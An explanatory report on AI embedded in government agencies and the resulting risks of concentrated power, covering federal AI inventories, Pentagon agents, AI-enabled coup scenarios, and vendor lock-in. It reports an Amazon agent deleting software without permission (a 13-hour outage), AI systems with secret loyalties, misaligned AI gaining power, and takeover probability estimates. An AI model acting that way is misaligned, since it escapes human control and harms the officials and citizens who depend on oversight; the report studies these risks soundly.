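# AI in government agencies and the risk of concentrated power

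## What does it mean to embed AI in government, and how far has it gone?

Governments have processed taxes, licences and benefit claims by computer for decades. Since about 2023, software has been able to take on new kinds of work. Large language models, AI systems that learn from large quantities of text and can read and write ordinary language, now summarise case files, draft memos and answer questions from the public, and governments have begun to give AI systems tasks that once needed an official's judgement. Supporters hope this will make services faster and cheaper. Some researchers in law and AI safety argue that moving work from officials to AI may also shift power to a few political leaders, to the companies that build the AI, or to the AI systems themselves. In the most serious versions of this argument, the shift leads to a coup, a lasting loss of human control or a war between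 major powers.

An *AI agent* is an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through software tools, with little or no human direction at each step. A chatbot answers a question and waits for the next one, while an agent assigned to settle an invoice can open the accounts system, find the contract, compare the amounts and send the payment. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction between agentic systems, which pursue complex goals, act with autonomy and affect their surroundings, and earlier systems, which only turned an input into an output.

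*Embedding* means giving AI systems a continuing part in an agency's work, so that the agency comes to rely on them. An office has embedded AI if it could no longer clear its caseload without the system, but not if an official has only tried a chatbot once. The *developer* is the company that trains an AI model and can update it, and in government it is usually an outside firm. *Concentration of power* is a shift that lets fewer people or systems make important decisions with less to stop them. A ministry that merges ten regional offices into one leaves fewer people making decisions, but the danger is small if courts, legislators and voters can overturn those decisions as easily as before.

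### From drafting to acting

AI can be embedded in government to four degrees. It can draft text, recommend a decision, make the decision, or act on the decision across connected systems. To see how these differ, suppose a veteran applies for disability pay and sends in medical and service records. Somebody has to decide whether the injury came from military service and how much the government owes.

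| Degree | What the AI system does with the claim | What the official still does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting | Summarises the medical file and writes a first version of the decision letter | Weighs the evidence, decides, corrects the letter and signs it |
| Recommending | Proposes an award with reasons, or marks the claim for closer checking | Accepts or rejects the proposal, perhaps after reading only the passages the system picked out |
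| Deciding | Grants or refuses the claim | Sets the rules in advance, checks a sample, hears appeals |
| Acting | Requests missing records, decides, orders the payment, changes the veteran's entries at other agencies, opens a fraud inquiry | Sets the goal and the limits, watches for faults, tries to stop or undo mistakes |

At the drafting level, the AI has no authority, though it can still do harm. New York City's MyCity chatbot only gave business owners information, but it wrongly told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, according to Rystrøm and colleagues.

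AI that makes recommendations is harder to classify, because a recommendation can steer a decision without appearing to. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services, which run the main US public health insurance programmes, receive 4 to 5 million claims a day and employ roughly 500 fraud investigators, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). That is 8,000 to 10,000 daily claims per investigator. About 250 AI models run daily to flag suspicious billing. Investigators still judge the cases that reach them, but the models strongly influence which cases do, and an investigator has little chance of noticing a fraud that no model flagged.

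Software was deciding benefits claims, or coming close to it, well before language models. Florida, Texas and California have used software with entirely hand-written rules to determine benefits eligibility, and caseworkers often reviewed a sample of the outputs before the results became final. Rystrøm and colleagues use these systems as their example of the simplest kind of software that people call AI. A system's authority doesn't depend on its sophistication, since a thirty-year-old rules engine that refuses claims has more power over a claimant than an advanced chatbot that drafts letters about them.

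An AI system that takes actions can spread an error further than one that only makes decisions. A wrong action may change records at three agencies before anyone looks, whereas a wrong refusal stays in one file until someone appeals. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon workers vibe-code 100,000 AI ‘agents’ to use on unclassified networks* (2026) describes a commercial case in which Kiro, an Amazon agent, reportedly tried to upgrade a piece of software by deleting it and starting again. Kiro did not need a person's permission to do this, and the resulting outage lasted 13 hours.

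Errors also compound over steps. According to FedTech, an Automated Decision Support system helped the Department of Veterans Affairs cut average claims processing time from 141 days to 81, and the department reported 94% accuracy on individual issues but 83% on whole claims. That gap is about what one would expect if a typical claim held three issues and mistakes were independent, since 0.94 × 0.94 × 0.94 is roughly 0.83. The figures cover the department's claims work as a whole, so they don't measure the AI's accuracy on its own. But by the same arithmetic, an AI agent that got each step right 94% of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 54% of the time.

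The usual remedy is a *human in the loop*, a rule that a person must approve an AI system's decision before it takes effect. Such a rule can turn a system that makes decisions back into one that recommends them, at least on paper. Its practical effect depends on whether the person has the time and information to disagree.

### Who could gain, and when it would be a catastrophe

Political leaders could gain power from AI in government. Today a president's orders pass through many people who can object, delay, leak or resign. Lawfare's *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* argues that AI agents may do none of these things and may obey the president and senior officers perfectly. Developers could gain power too, because a company that can update a model can change how every office that relies on it works. Where US agencies disclosed who built a system, contractors had helped build 72% of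 the fully deployed uses, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

Finally, power could pass to the AI systems themselves. A *misaligned* system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, could use the access an agency gave it to gain power. Power could also shift without any such aims if people gradually stop making the decisions that the systems handle.

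Most of what goes wrong with AI in government will be ordinary bad government rather than catastrophe: claims wrongly refused, decisions nobody can explain, and money wasted. Brookings points to failures in the Netherlands and Australia that caused serious financial and psychological hardship, and the Dutch one helped bring down the government. The government's fall is also evidence that the Dutch system could correct itself, since the public learned of the harm and ministers lost office over it.

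The outcome becomes catastrophic when people can no longer correct it. A leader might control so much of the state that no court, legislature or election can remove him, or people might be unable to take decisions back from AI systems they no longer control. War between nuclear-armed powers is also catastrophic, because nobody can repair the damage afterwards. A government can do a great deal of harm with AI without the outcome being catastrophic in this sense, and the outcome can be catastrophic even while public services run well and most claimants are satisfied.

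### The US federal inventory

The United States publishes more about its use of AI than most governments, so it is the best place to look for numbers. Each year federal agencies must list their AI "use cases" for the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency spending and management. OMB released the 2025 list on the code-sharing site GitHub on 14 April 2026. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reported that the list holds 3,611 use cases, of which 1,818 were deployed or in pilot.

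Both the growth and the 1,818 figure should be read with caution. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports a 105% increase over 2024, from a base of 1,757. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* gives nearly 70%, which fits the fuller 2024 total of 2,133 in FedScoop's *The US government’s annual tally of AI uses is on its way*. The lower figure is better, but it partly reflects changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which its spokeswoman attributed to more comprehensive reporting, not a change in actual use. Without NASA in either year, growth falls to about 51%.

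*The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, AI Analytics' unofficial rebuild of OMB's file, lists 1,040 uses as deployed and 440 as in pilot, or 1,480 in total. The difference between this total and 1,818 is 338, exactly the number of entries with no listed stage, so the 1,818 figure probably includes those entries as if they were running. Another 1,479 uses had not yet reached a pilot, and agencies had retired 314.

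Much of the government's AI is not on the list. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not report, and other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic and applied research. Brookings notes that the list also omits whatever the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting office, did with AI. Under OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), agencies may report twenty common uses collectively rather than in separate entries, unless they are high-impact. These include writing first drafts of documents, summarising long reports, sorting incoming email and generating code, which together make up a large part of what language models do in an office.

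Rulemaking shows why the use of AI in drafting deserves more attention. Agencies write regulations that bind the public, and they must be able to give reasons for them. *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (Newhouse, 2026) reported in July that, amid the administration's push to deregulate, concerns were mounting that AI could make agency decisions harder to explain and defend. Drafting matters more in rulemaking than in most government work because the text itself becomes the decision once an official signs it. An official who cannot say why a clause is there has given up part of their responsibility for that decision.

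### What the Pentagon means by an agent

The Pentagon, which the inventory omits, has the most AI users of any US government department. In December 2025 it opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives military and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. By the end of August 2026 the platform had gained more than 1.7 million unique users out of some 3 million personnel, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil*. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) takes its headline figure from a top defence official, who gave it in September. If both numbers are right, at least 300,000 people joined within a few weeks. That is possible, since the platform added versions of ChatGPT and Grok on 31 August, but the two counts may also use different methods.

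The platform gained agents in March 2026, when Google added a tool called Agent Designer. A user describes a task in ordinary language, and the tool builds an assistant for it, with no programming. Within five weeks, staff had built over 103,000 agents and used them 1.1 million times, an unnamed Pentagon official told Breaking Defense.

The average agent had therefore run about eleven times. The official also gave a current rate of 180,000 sessions a week, which is below the average of 220,000 or more a week that the total implies. Many people seem to have built an agent to see what it would do and then stopped using it. People have kept building agents, and Defense One's *How to scale agents across defense and national security agencies*, a page sponsored by Google, now puts the number at more than half a million.

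*Launch of Agent Designer*, from the Department of War (the Pentagon's new name), describes "custom AI assistants" that carry out multi-step tasks, take in data from several sources and pass from one team to another. Its examples are writing after-action reports, producing memos from images and analysing financial data. *Gemini for Government* (Kelly, 2026), written for Google, adds notes for meetings, award submissions and project checklists. The agents handle unclassified work, and a person is supposed to review the output before submitting it. Most of these examples are drafting on the scale above. Many of the 103,000 would not meet the stricter definition of an agent, and look more like saved instructions for a chatbot.

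Even so, some of the gains are real. An agent that a Pentagon team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber task from 100 hours to 15, according to the team's leader, cited in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

The Army's cyber command has gone further towards letting AI act. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, told a conference in October 2026 that it is building a workforce of AI agents to secure, defend and attack networks. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) reports that he said all of the work still had a human in the loop. His staff watch each agent to decide whether it can do a task alone or needs a person checking, and they plan to give it more freedom as it proves itself. This is a sensible way to run a trial, and it is also how authority would pass to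 AI in practice. A headquarters could remove one approval after another, each time on the basis of a good record, with no need for a law or order announcing the change.

Estonia has the most ambitious civilian design among the cases here. Its public assistant, Bürokratt, began as a hand-coded chatbot, and the government is adding a language model that can look up information in the state's data systems to answer harder questions. The long-term plan is for Bürokratt to coordinate the AI agents of different government bodies, so that citizens deal with one interface. Rystrøm and colleagues treat this as an early vision and say agentic systems are still in their infancy. They also know of no evaluation that accurately measures how well such systems do administrative work, which is a reason for concern about plans to connect several of them.

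### Why counting uses does not measure authority

In mid-2026, a Lawfare article judged that the most advanced AI had yet to "fundamentally transform" the US executive branch, and suggested the technology's limits and bureaucratic inertia as possible reasons. The evidence is mostly consistent with that judgement. Nearly 60% of the federal AI uses with a known stage were in pilot or earlier, and the Pentagon's AI agents mainly write drafts. Some individual programmes have moved faster than the branch as a whole. For a veteran whose claim takes 81 days instead of 141, the change is already substantial. The article also argues that many of the risks it describes require only technology that already exists or is under development.

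The number of AI use cases is a poor measure of how far AI is embedded in government. OMB defines a use case as a specific scenario in which AI serves an agency's mission, which covers almost anything. According to Brookings, some agencies listed ordinary statistical programming languages, occasionally more than once. An agency that lets one system decide every claim would report fewer use cases than an agency with a hundred drafting tools, which may have delegated no decisions to AI.

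The "high-impact" label is more informative. Agencies gave it to 445 of the 3,611 uses, and it requires them to test and monitor the system and offer appeals where appropriate. The Biden administration's version of the category covered AI that would "control or significantly influence" an outcome, while the Trump administration's covers only AI that is "the principal basis" for one. Valerie Wirtschafter, who wrote the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the newer definition was extremely narrow. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, said in the same article that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision at all than whether it is the principal basis.

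In Brookings' comparison of the 2024 and 2025 lists, 32 uses lost their high-risk status, including nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. In more than half of the cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Two agencies inside the Department of Homeland Security read the rule in opposite ways. Immigration and Customs Enforcement took uses off the high-impact list on this ground, while Customs and Border Protection kept the label on systems whose output was not the sole basis for action. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI which supports the evaluation of job applicants likely falls outside the stricter category. Yet such AI can shape the choice of whom to hire if the hiring manager meets only the candidates it ranked highly.

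The public record has little detail even for the uses that carry the label. Agencies reported an established appeal process for 16 of the 445, and AI Analytics found no answer either way for 317. Those 317 may still have an appeal process, but an outsider can't tell. OMB's list of data fields has a question about fail-safes and another about operator training, but none about whether a person must approve the output before it takes effect.

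Measuring delegated authority requires knowing, for each kind of decision, whether the AI's output can take effect without a person, how many such decisions it handles, how often officials overrule it, what other systems it can change, and how quickly someone could reverse the result. The overrule rate would probably be the most informative. If officials approve 999 of every 1,000 recommendations, either the system is very good or the officials have stopped checking, and the published inventory does not contain enough information to tell which.

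## Why could replacing officials with AI give leaders more power?

An official who can overrule an AI system can usually also refuse an order from above. Officials' ability to refuse informally limits what a president or minister can do. Some researchers worry that AI would remove this limit, because a ruler with obedient AI systems would need fewer people to carry out orders.

### Why rulers need other people

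In 1952 Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, a general who had just won the presidency, would sit in the Oval Office saying "Do this! Do that!" and find that nothing happened. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein recalls the remark in *The Unitary Artificial Executive* (2025) to show how the government's scale limits a president's control. A president has nearly 3 million employees in some 400 agencies, and they can stall a directive, misread it, or never find out what the president wanted.

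Taking power illegally requires even more cooperation. In *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an August 2025 interview on the AXRP podcast, Davidson, an AI strategy researcher, describes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, part of the armed forces takes over. In an executive coup, a legitimate head of state removes the checks on his power one by one until none works.

Davidson takes his account of military coups from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so most side with whoever seems to have won. Plotters therefore seize radio stations and announce victory, and a minority can succeed if nobody contradicts the announcement. But the new rulers then need the rest of the country to keep working. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one after discontent spread through society.

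Executive coups are slower. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which was a healthy democracy for decades but which most observers regarded as authoritarian by 2020. A leader attempting such a coup needs supporters in the courts, the legislature and the ministries, and he has to give them a cause they can defend, which rules out the most blatant power grabs. If AI systems did the work, he would need fewer supporters and would have less need to justify his actions.

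The argument assumes that AI will be able to do the officials' jobs, that its builders will make it obey the leader even when he breaks the law, and that nothing else will replace the officials as a check on his power. These are large assumptions, and people who reject the conclusion usually reject one of them.

### Singular loyalty

In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar use the term *singular loyalty* for an AI workforce openly built to obey one leader or a small group above all else. This differs from secret loyalty, in which an AI system hides whom it serves.

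In one scenario, a popular president announces that he will deploy AI systems throughout the executive branch. He demands that they prioritize his directives and only minimally check whether orders are legal. The press protests and officials resign, but he still replaces staff with loyal AI systems. He pressures the courts, and they let it continue.

The president in this story does everything in public, and he may not have broken any law by the time the officials have resigned. Resigning is also a check they can use only once. If he later gives an order they would have refused, they will no longer be there to refuse it.

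Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in government and the armed forces, and don't expect it to be slavishly loyal by default. But they give reasons why the pressure might fail. Leaders have ordinary reasons to want obedient systems, even when they aren't thinking of seizing power, and their existing authority makes the demand sound reasonable. It is also hard to specify what an AI system should do when authorities disagree about the law. In their military scenario, officials train robots to follow both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. War or an emergency would leave less time to debate these issues.

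A leader would not have to replace everyone with AI. The three authors worry most about the armed forces, and Davidson told AXRP that 10% of military AI systems might be enough if the other 90% did nothing in a crisis. In civilian government, they are especially concerned about bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions, where replacing a few hundred officials could matter more than replacing a hundred thousand claims processors.

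The same technology could keep such a leader in power. Strikes are much less effective when AI can do the strikers' work, and a ruler could use AI to replace even the allies who helped him. Past dictators always needed allies, who sometimes removed them from power.

All of this assumes AI much more capable than what existed in April 2025. Forethought considers systems that surpass top human experts in fields such as strategic planning and public administration, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. The Pentagon's custom assistants mostly draft documents and are far less capable than those systems.

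### A model of the president at every desk

Rozenshtein thinks existing AI tools, or ones that developers could build within a few years, would be enough to change the presidency, and he describes five mechanisms through which this could happen.

Four of them widen what a president can do:

- **Emergency powers.** AI-assisted attacks would create more emergencies, in which courts usually defer to the president. The United States already has more than 40 national emergencies in force.
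- **Total enforcement.** Prosecutors now have to choose their cases. A single AI system could identify every foreigner who has overstayed a visa and start action against all of them. Congress set many penalties high on the assumption that officials would overlook minor violations.
- **Control of information.** The government could send each citizen a different message, in such volume that opponents go unheard. The First Amendment doesn't restrict the government's own speech.
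- **Secrecy in national security.** Classification would hide AI systems that even their operators can't explain, and some, as in a cyber exchange that Rozenshtein imagines, would act before any overseer knew.

The fifth mechanism gives the president control over how officials use all these powers. It builds on the *unitary executive theory*, which holds that the US Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore control everyone who exercises it. The Supreme Court has moved towards this view, but until now no president could exercise such control, because nobody can follow what millions of people are deciding.

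Rozenshtein thinks an AI model could check agencies' work for the president. Developers would train the model, which Rozenshtein calls "TrumpGPT", on the president's speeches, policy statements, executive orders and social media posts, and would keep it up to date. Agencies would run their work through it. It would check each memo against the president's priorities, screen agendas and score recommendations by how well they matched his predicted preferences.

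A president has time for perhaps 20 or 30 major issues, and the model would supply a view on everything else. It could compare a rule on wetlands permits with his energy policy, or guidance on organic food labels with his plans for farming. To keep it accurate, staff would occasionally show the president a few of its decisions and correct it where he disagreed.

That last step looks weak. Suppose the model shapes a million decisions a year and the president reviews ten a week, or 520 a year. If the model has a slant that affects one decision in a thousand, he will see an example of it about once every two years. And if he has never thought about organic labels, he has no preference for the model to follow. Its answer will depend on who chose the training texts and wrote its instructions, so some of the new power would go to the president's staff or to the developer.

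Leaders could also use AI to monitor officials who keep their jobs. Rozenshtein gives an example from early 2025, when the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) used a Meta model, Llama 2, to classify federal employees' replies to an email that offered them deferred resignation. DOGE later asked employees what they had accomplished that week and used AI to judge whether their work was critical. Rozenshtein infers that the same tools could rate messages for loyalty or dissent. He doesn't show that the government has done this, but it would require little technical change. An employee who knows that a model reads every memo may stop putting objections in writing.

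In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), US Army lawyer Jason DiNapoli replies that a president would gain more from using AI to gather information from agencies than from using it to pass preferences down to them. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that receives classified and unclassified data from AI agents in each department. Most current limits on government AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which he says don't legally bind the president. He also warns that a model that tends to flatter could create an echo chamber at the top of government.

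DiNapoli's model would make a president better informed, but Truman complained that people wouldn't act. A president who knew exactly which office was stalling would still need somebody to make it comply. The two designs would work well together, since a president could use one to find resistance and the other to overcome it.

### Redirecting an agency with one instruction

Officials also slow change because there are so many of them. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, compare the civil service to ballast. A new president can sign sweeping orders, but little happens until thousands of people change what they do, and replacing those people is a huge undertaking. Changing the rules an AI system follows is much easier. Schneier and Sanders argue that a leader could turn an automated welfare programme against one group by changing a single prompt, the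 written instructions given to a model.

Suppose a minister wants to make fewer awards for the disability claims in the previous section. With 4,000 claims officers, he has to issue guidance, train the officers to apply it and answer those who ask whether it is legal. Any of them can send the guidance to a reporter. If one AI system decides the claims, he only needs someone to add a sentence to its standing instructions telling it to treat unclear medical evidence as evidence against the claimant. Every office applies the new rule that afternoon. The law on disability pay hasn't changed, and perhaps five people know why awards are falling.

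A good government could use the same method to end a cruel policy in an afternoon, and Schneier and Sanders accept that AI could help new leaders carry out voters' wishes quickly. But they worry that whoever holds office gets control of the whole bureaucracy at once. That makes every change of government matter more and gives incumbents another reason to fear losing.

### Four checks that could weaken

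In Lawfare, O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter identify four checks on a president that AI agents could weaken. Rozenshtein is also an author of the lecture on the five mechanisms, so the two are not independent judgements.

The most familiar check officials place on leaders is *refusal*. US law protects federal employees who refuse to break the law, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. Employees may also refuse because of their consciences or political views. An AI agent has no career to lose and can't be imprisoned, so it will refuse only if someone has built it to.

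*Exposure* depends on insiders who speak up, which is how the public learned of the My Lai massacre, the Pentagon Papers and the abuses at Abu Ghraib. Developers would design government AI to keep secrets, and officials may therefore give it the work they least want reported. Software can record everything it does more fully than any witness could remember, but the record only helps if someone outside the executive can obtain it.

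If the government acts fast enough, courts have no time to review an action before it is complete. A judge can stop a deportation programme that takes months to set up. If AI agents do the same work in minutes, the people affected have to sue afterwards, which is harder, especially against the federal government, and may not repair the harm.

*Attribution* means being able to tell who acted. People can usually find out whether someone is a federal officer, but an AI agent can act online without revealing who runs it. If such an agent hacked a rival politician, the victim might never be able to prove that the government was responsible.

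Keeping officials in their posts would preserve people who can refuse orders or speak out about them. It would do little for court review or for tracing actions to the people responsible, because officials who use AI tools can also act very fast and anonymously. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter describe what would happen by default, but legislators could require different designs, including law-following AI, which refuses unlawful orders.

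### Fifty officials or one model

Replacing many officials with one AI model can make an unlawful order more likely to be carried out, even if the model is as likely to refuse as each official was. Suppose the order needs the cooperation of 50 officials, and each has a 5% chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^50, or about 8%. Now suppose one AI model fills all 50 posts and also has a 5% chance of refusing. Every copy gives the same answer, so the chance that all 50 comply is 95%.

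In both cases, an average of 2.5 of the 50 posts refuse an unlawful order. The officials' refusals are spread across different orders, so almost every unlawful order meets at least one. The model refuses in all 50 posts at once on one order in twenty, and in none of them on the other nineteen.

This correlation can also work against the leader. When the model refuses, it refuses in all 50 posts, and he can't pass the job to a more willing official. If its developer had trained it to refuse 99% of unlawful orders, only 1% would get through. A single model can therefore be a much better check than 50 officials or a much worse one, depending on how its developer trained it and who can change it.

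The 8% figure often overstates the officials' strength, because it assumes that they decide independently and that the leader needs all of them.

| Who holds the 50 posts | Chance that the order succeeds |
| --- | --- |
| 50 officials who decide independently, all of them essential | 8% |
| 50 officials in ten offices, where everyone follows the head of the office | 60% |
| 50 officials who decide independently, where the leader can work around any five | 96% |
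| One AI model in all 50 posts | 95% |

Officials who copy their superiors are a weaker check, and if the leader can work around a few refusals, officials stop almost nothing. Human refusal works best when an order needs a series of approvals and the leader can't skip any of them. Officials he works around can still tell others about the order. In the third row, the order nearly always succeeds, but at least one person refuses it 92% of the time.

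The model's 5% could also change, because a leader with a private copy could reword an order until the model accepted it. Sounding out 50 officials, by contrast, would warn them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar add that a head of state with exclusive access to powerful AI could ask it whether the military's systems were loyal enough to support a coup.

### Do bureaucracies just pass orders down?

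In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi say they think that hopes and fears about obedient AI share a mistaken picture of government. They object that passing orders down is only one part of what a bureaucracy does. They are responding to Dean Ball, among others. Shortly before he became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Ball observed that a chief executive's commands lose some fidelity at each level of management, and predicted that millions of AI agents would soon respond to those commands in unison. He linked this to the unitary executive.

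Much of the rest of officials' work is settling conflicts between goals that the leader has never ranked. For example, the Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help. There is no formula for how much of one to trade for the other. Officials at every level work out compromises with one another and revise the goals as they learn more. Even a very capable AI system can't find the best answer to such a question if none exists.

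Farrell and Shalizi also doubt that AI would give leaders a clear view of what happens below them. Chinese leaders have used statistics such as economic growth to judge provincial officials, who responded by manipulating the numbers. If leaders rely on AI-written reports, officials can tamper with the documents that the AI reads. A system that filters out unwelcome facts can lead to disaster. In Maoist China, provinces exaggerated their harvests, the central government took grain based on those figures, and more than 30 million people starved.

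They make a "hesitant bet" that bureaucracies using AI will be harder to control than critics fear or supporters hope. They also cite DOGE, which used AI for many open-ended tasks and often did them very badly.

Their critique mostly weakens the idea that a president could use AI to govern *well* from the centre. It gives less reason to doubt that he could use it to grab power. Ordering tax audits of a hundred critics or refusing to certify an election doesn't require a wise balance between competing goals. Power can still shift to the top when a question has no correct answer. If nobody can say how the jobs agency should have balanced stimulus against relief, whoever writes the AI system's instructions gets to make a decision that hundreds of officials once argued over.

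Some of their doubts concern limits of current language models, which later models may overcome. The argument about conflicting goals would still apply if AI improved. So would the argument about officials who manipulate what their superiors see, unless AI replaced all of those officials. Even then, citizens and companies could give the system false information.

Courts, legislatures and the public will have AI too, and it could help them resist. Davidson argues that outsiders can use AI to analyse and advise, but they can't install their own model in an agency or give it the agency's legal powers. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter add that a president can act alone, while members of Congress have to agree with one another first. Better tools would probably help the other branches most where they are already willing to act.

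### Who should officials answer to?

There is a democratic case for more control from the top. Voters choose a president partly for his programme, and nobody elected the officials who stall it. The Supreme Court has stressed that only the president and vice president are elected by the whole nation. Taken further, this reasoning implies that an AI system which applied the president's preferences to every decision would make government as accountable as possible. Rozenshtein thinks the unitary executive theory leads to this conclusion, but he rejects it because he believes friction, professional independence and expert dissent protect people from tyranny.

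His objection is strongest against unlawful orders, because voters also elect Congress, and an official who refuses to break a law is carrying out a decision that elected people made. The objection is weaker when the order is lawful and the official merely dislikes it. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter themselves see significant benefits in a president who can carry out his agenda, and they say reasonable people disagree about how much friction is good. On the thousands of small questions that no candidate mentioned, a model's guess about the president's preferences has little to do with what anyone voted for.

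Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* contrasts people who want officials to respond to the leader with reformers who want them to respond to the public. The reformers would give officials more freedom and better information about what people need. Both groups complain about slow government and might buy the same software, so it is hard to tell from a purchase of AI tools which group is winning.

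Officials' independence can also do serious harm. Farrell and Shalizi describe local officials in China who bend policies to their own advantage and use force to stop citizens from complaining to the central government. A leader who made such officials comply could make people's lives better. Officials can use the same discretion to protect a claimant from an unfair rule or to demand a bribe, and in either case they can tell their superiors that local circumstances required it.

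According to *DOGE's Flops Shouldn't Spell Doom for AI in Government*, 30,000 Americans die each year while waiting for a decision on disability benefits, and AI could shorten the wait by reviewing documents first. These delays come from a lack of capacity rather than from officials resisting orders, so they don't protect anyone from tyranny. A government could use AI to clear the backlog and still keep people in the jobs where the ability to refuse an order matters, though this is harder if it buys one system to do everything.

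### How likely is an AI-enabled coup?

In the August 2025 interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". His estimate for a takeover by AI itself is roughly the same. The description of the Cognitive Revolution episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) gives his estimate as 10% over the next 30 years.

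To explain the figure, he said he expects a few companies to develop extremely capable AI and their leaders to use it to gain some extra influence. He thinks it is less likely that a company leader would do something as drastic as building in a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. He gave each of these two steps a probability of about 40% as an illustration.

Multiplying 40% by 40% gives 16%, which Davidson treated as roughly 10%. Small changes in the inputs change the result a lot. Two steps of 30% would give 9%, and two of 50% would give 25%. He wondered aloud whether his answer should be higher, since a coup could come from a company or from the head of state and the two risks might add up.

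That remark matters for the argument about officials because the steps Davidson multiplied were for a coup by a company, and he gave no separate figure for a president who automates the executive branch. He said that AI that is loyal to one person could be enough for an executive coup, without any secret plan or superhuman strategist. In his scenario, tension with China speeds up the adoption of military AI, and the president insists that it follow the commander-in-chief, as weapons always have. Davidson isn't confident that a literal reading of the US Constitution would forbid this, though he thinks it would violate the document's spirit.

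History gives some support for taking the presidential route more seriously than a military one. Mature democracies have rarely had military coups, but Davidson points to Venezuela and Hungary as countries where elected leaders weakened the checks on their power without AI. He sees a very large risk in China and Russia, whose leaders have already removed many of the obstacles. None of these cases shows how much difference AI would make, and no country has yet replaced enough officials with AI to test this.

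## What power does a company gain when a government depends on its AI?

A president who replaces officials with AI still needs the company that supplies it. The company can raise the price, change the next version, forbid some uses or stop selling, and the people who run it answer to shareholders, not voters. How much power this gives them depends on how easily the government can stop using the company's AI and what it can do to the company in return.

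The best evidence comes from a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models. They fell out in February 2026 over two military uses that Anthropic would not permit, and the Pentagon then excluded the company as a security risk. Anthropic sued in California and in Washington. The court papers describe how a government deals with its AI supplier in much more detail than either side would normally publish.

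### Lock-in

*Lock-in* occurs when leaving a supplier becomes too expensive or slow to be practical. The supplier can then charge more at renewal and hold out for better terms. Lock-in can begin with a very low price. In 2025, AI companies let US federal agencies use their tools for almost nothing. Anthropic's agreement with the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, covered all three branches of government.

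While access is cheap, an agency has little reason to limit its use of a model. Staff build assistants on the model and write procedures around it, and managers leave posts unfilled because the work is getting done. The agency faces the cost of switching only when the contract ends. Suppose moving a benefits office to another supplier would cost $20 million in retraining, testing and new software. Over a five-year contract, the current supplier could charge $4 million a year more than a rival before the office would save money by leaving.

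In November 2026, Sterling Thomas, chief scientist at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that agencies had relied heavily on AI trials and discounts and would soon pay full price. ExecutiveGov reported that he expects federal AI use to slow over the next eight to ten months. Many suppliers charge by the amount of data a model processes, so an agency's bill grows as it moves from a trial to daily use.

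If Thomas is right, the slowdown will be evidence against deep lock-in, because an agency that cuts back when the price rises can still do without the tool. It would be more worrying if prices rose sharply and use didn't fall.

An agency can also prepare to leave a supplier. Thomas suggested *open-weight models*, which an agency can run on its own machines, so that no supplier can later change their price or withdraw them. Many of these models come from foreign developers, which restricts their federal use, though US companies have started to release more. Thomas also thought agencies could build their own agent software and try different models in it.

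The Anthropic dispute was an unplanned test of lock-in. On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government's personnel office blocked Claude immediately and that the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The health department told staff to find out what depended on it.

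The Pentagon gave itself six months to stop using Anthropic's models. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), citing CNBC, says that the military used them in the Iran war even after talks with the company collapsed. By November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said it was not using Claude for "war activities". Leaving therefore seems to have been quick for offices that used Claude as a general assistant and slow, but possible, for the military. A judge suspended the wider ban on 26 March, so the civilian agencies never found out how a permanent break would have affected them.

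### Control of updates

A company that could disable its AI or change the AI's behaviour in the middle of a military operation would have enormous power over the armed forces using it. Michael wrote in a memo of 2 March 2026 that Anthropic could do this with Claude, but the government later backed away from the claim, and nobody rebutted Anthropic's evidence that it couldn't.

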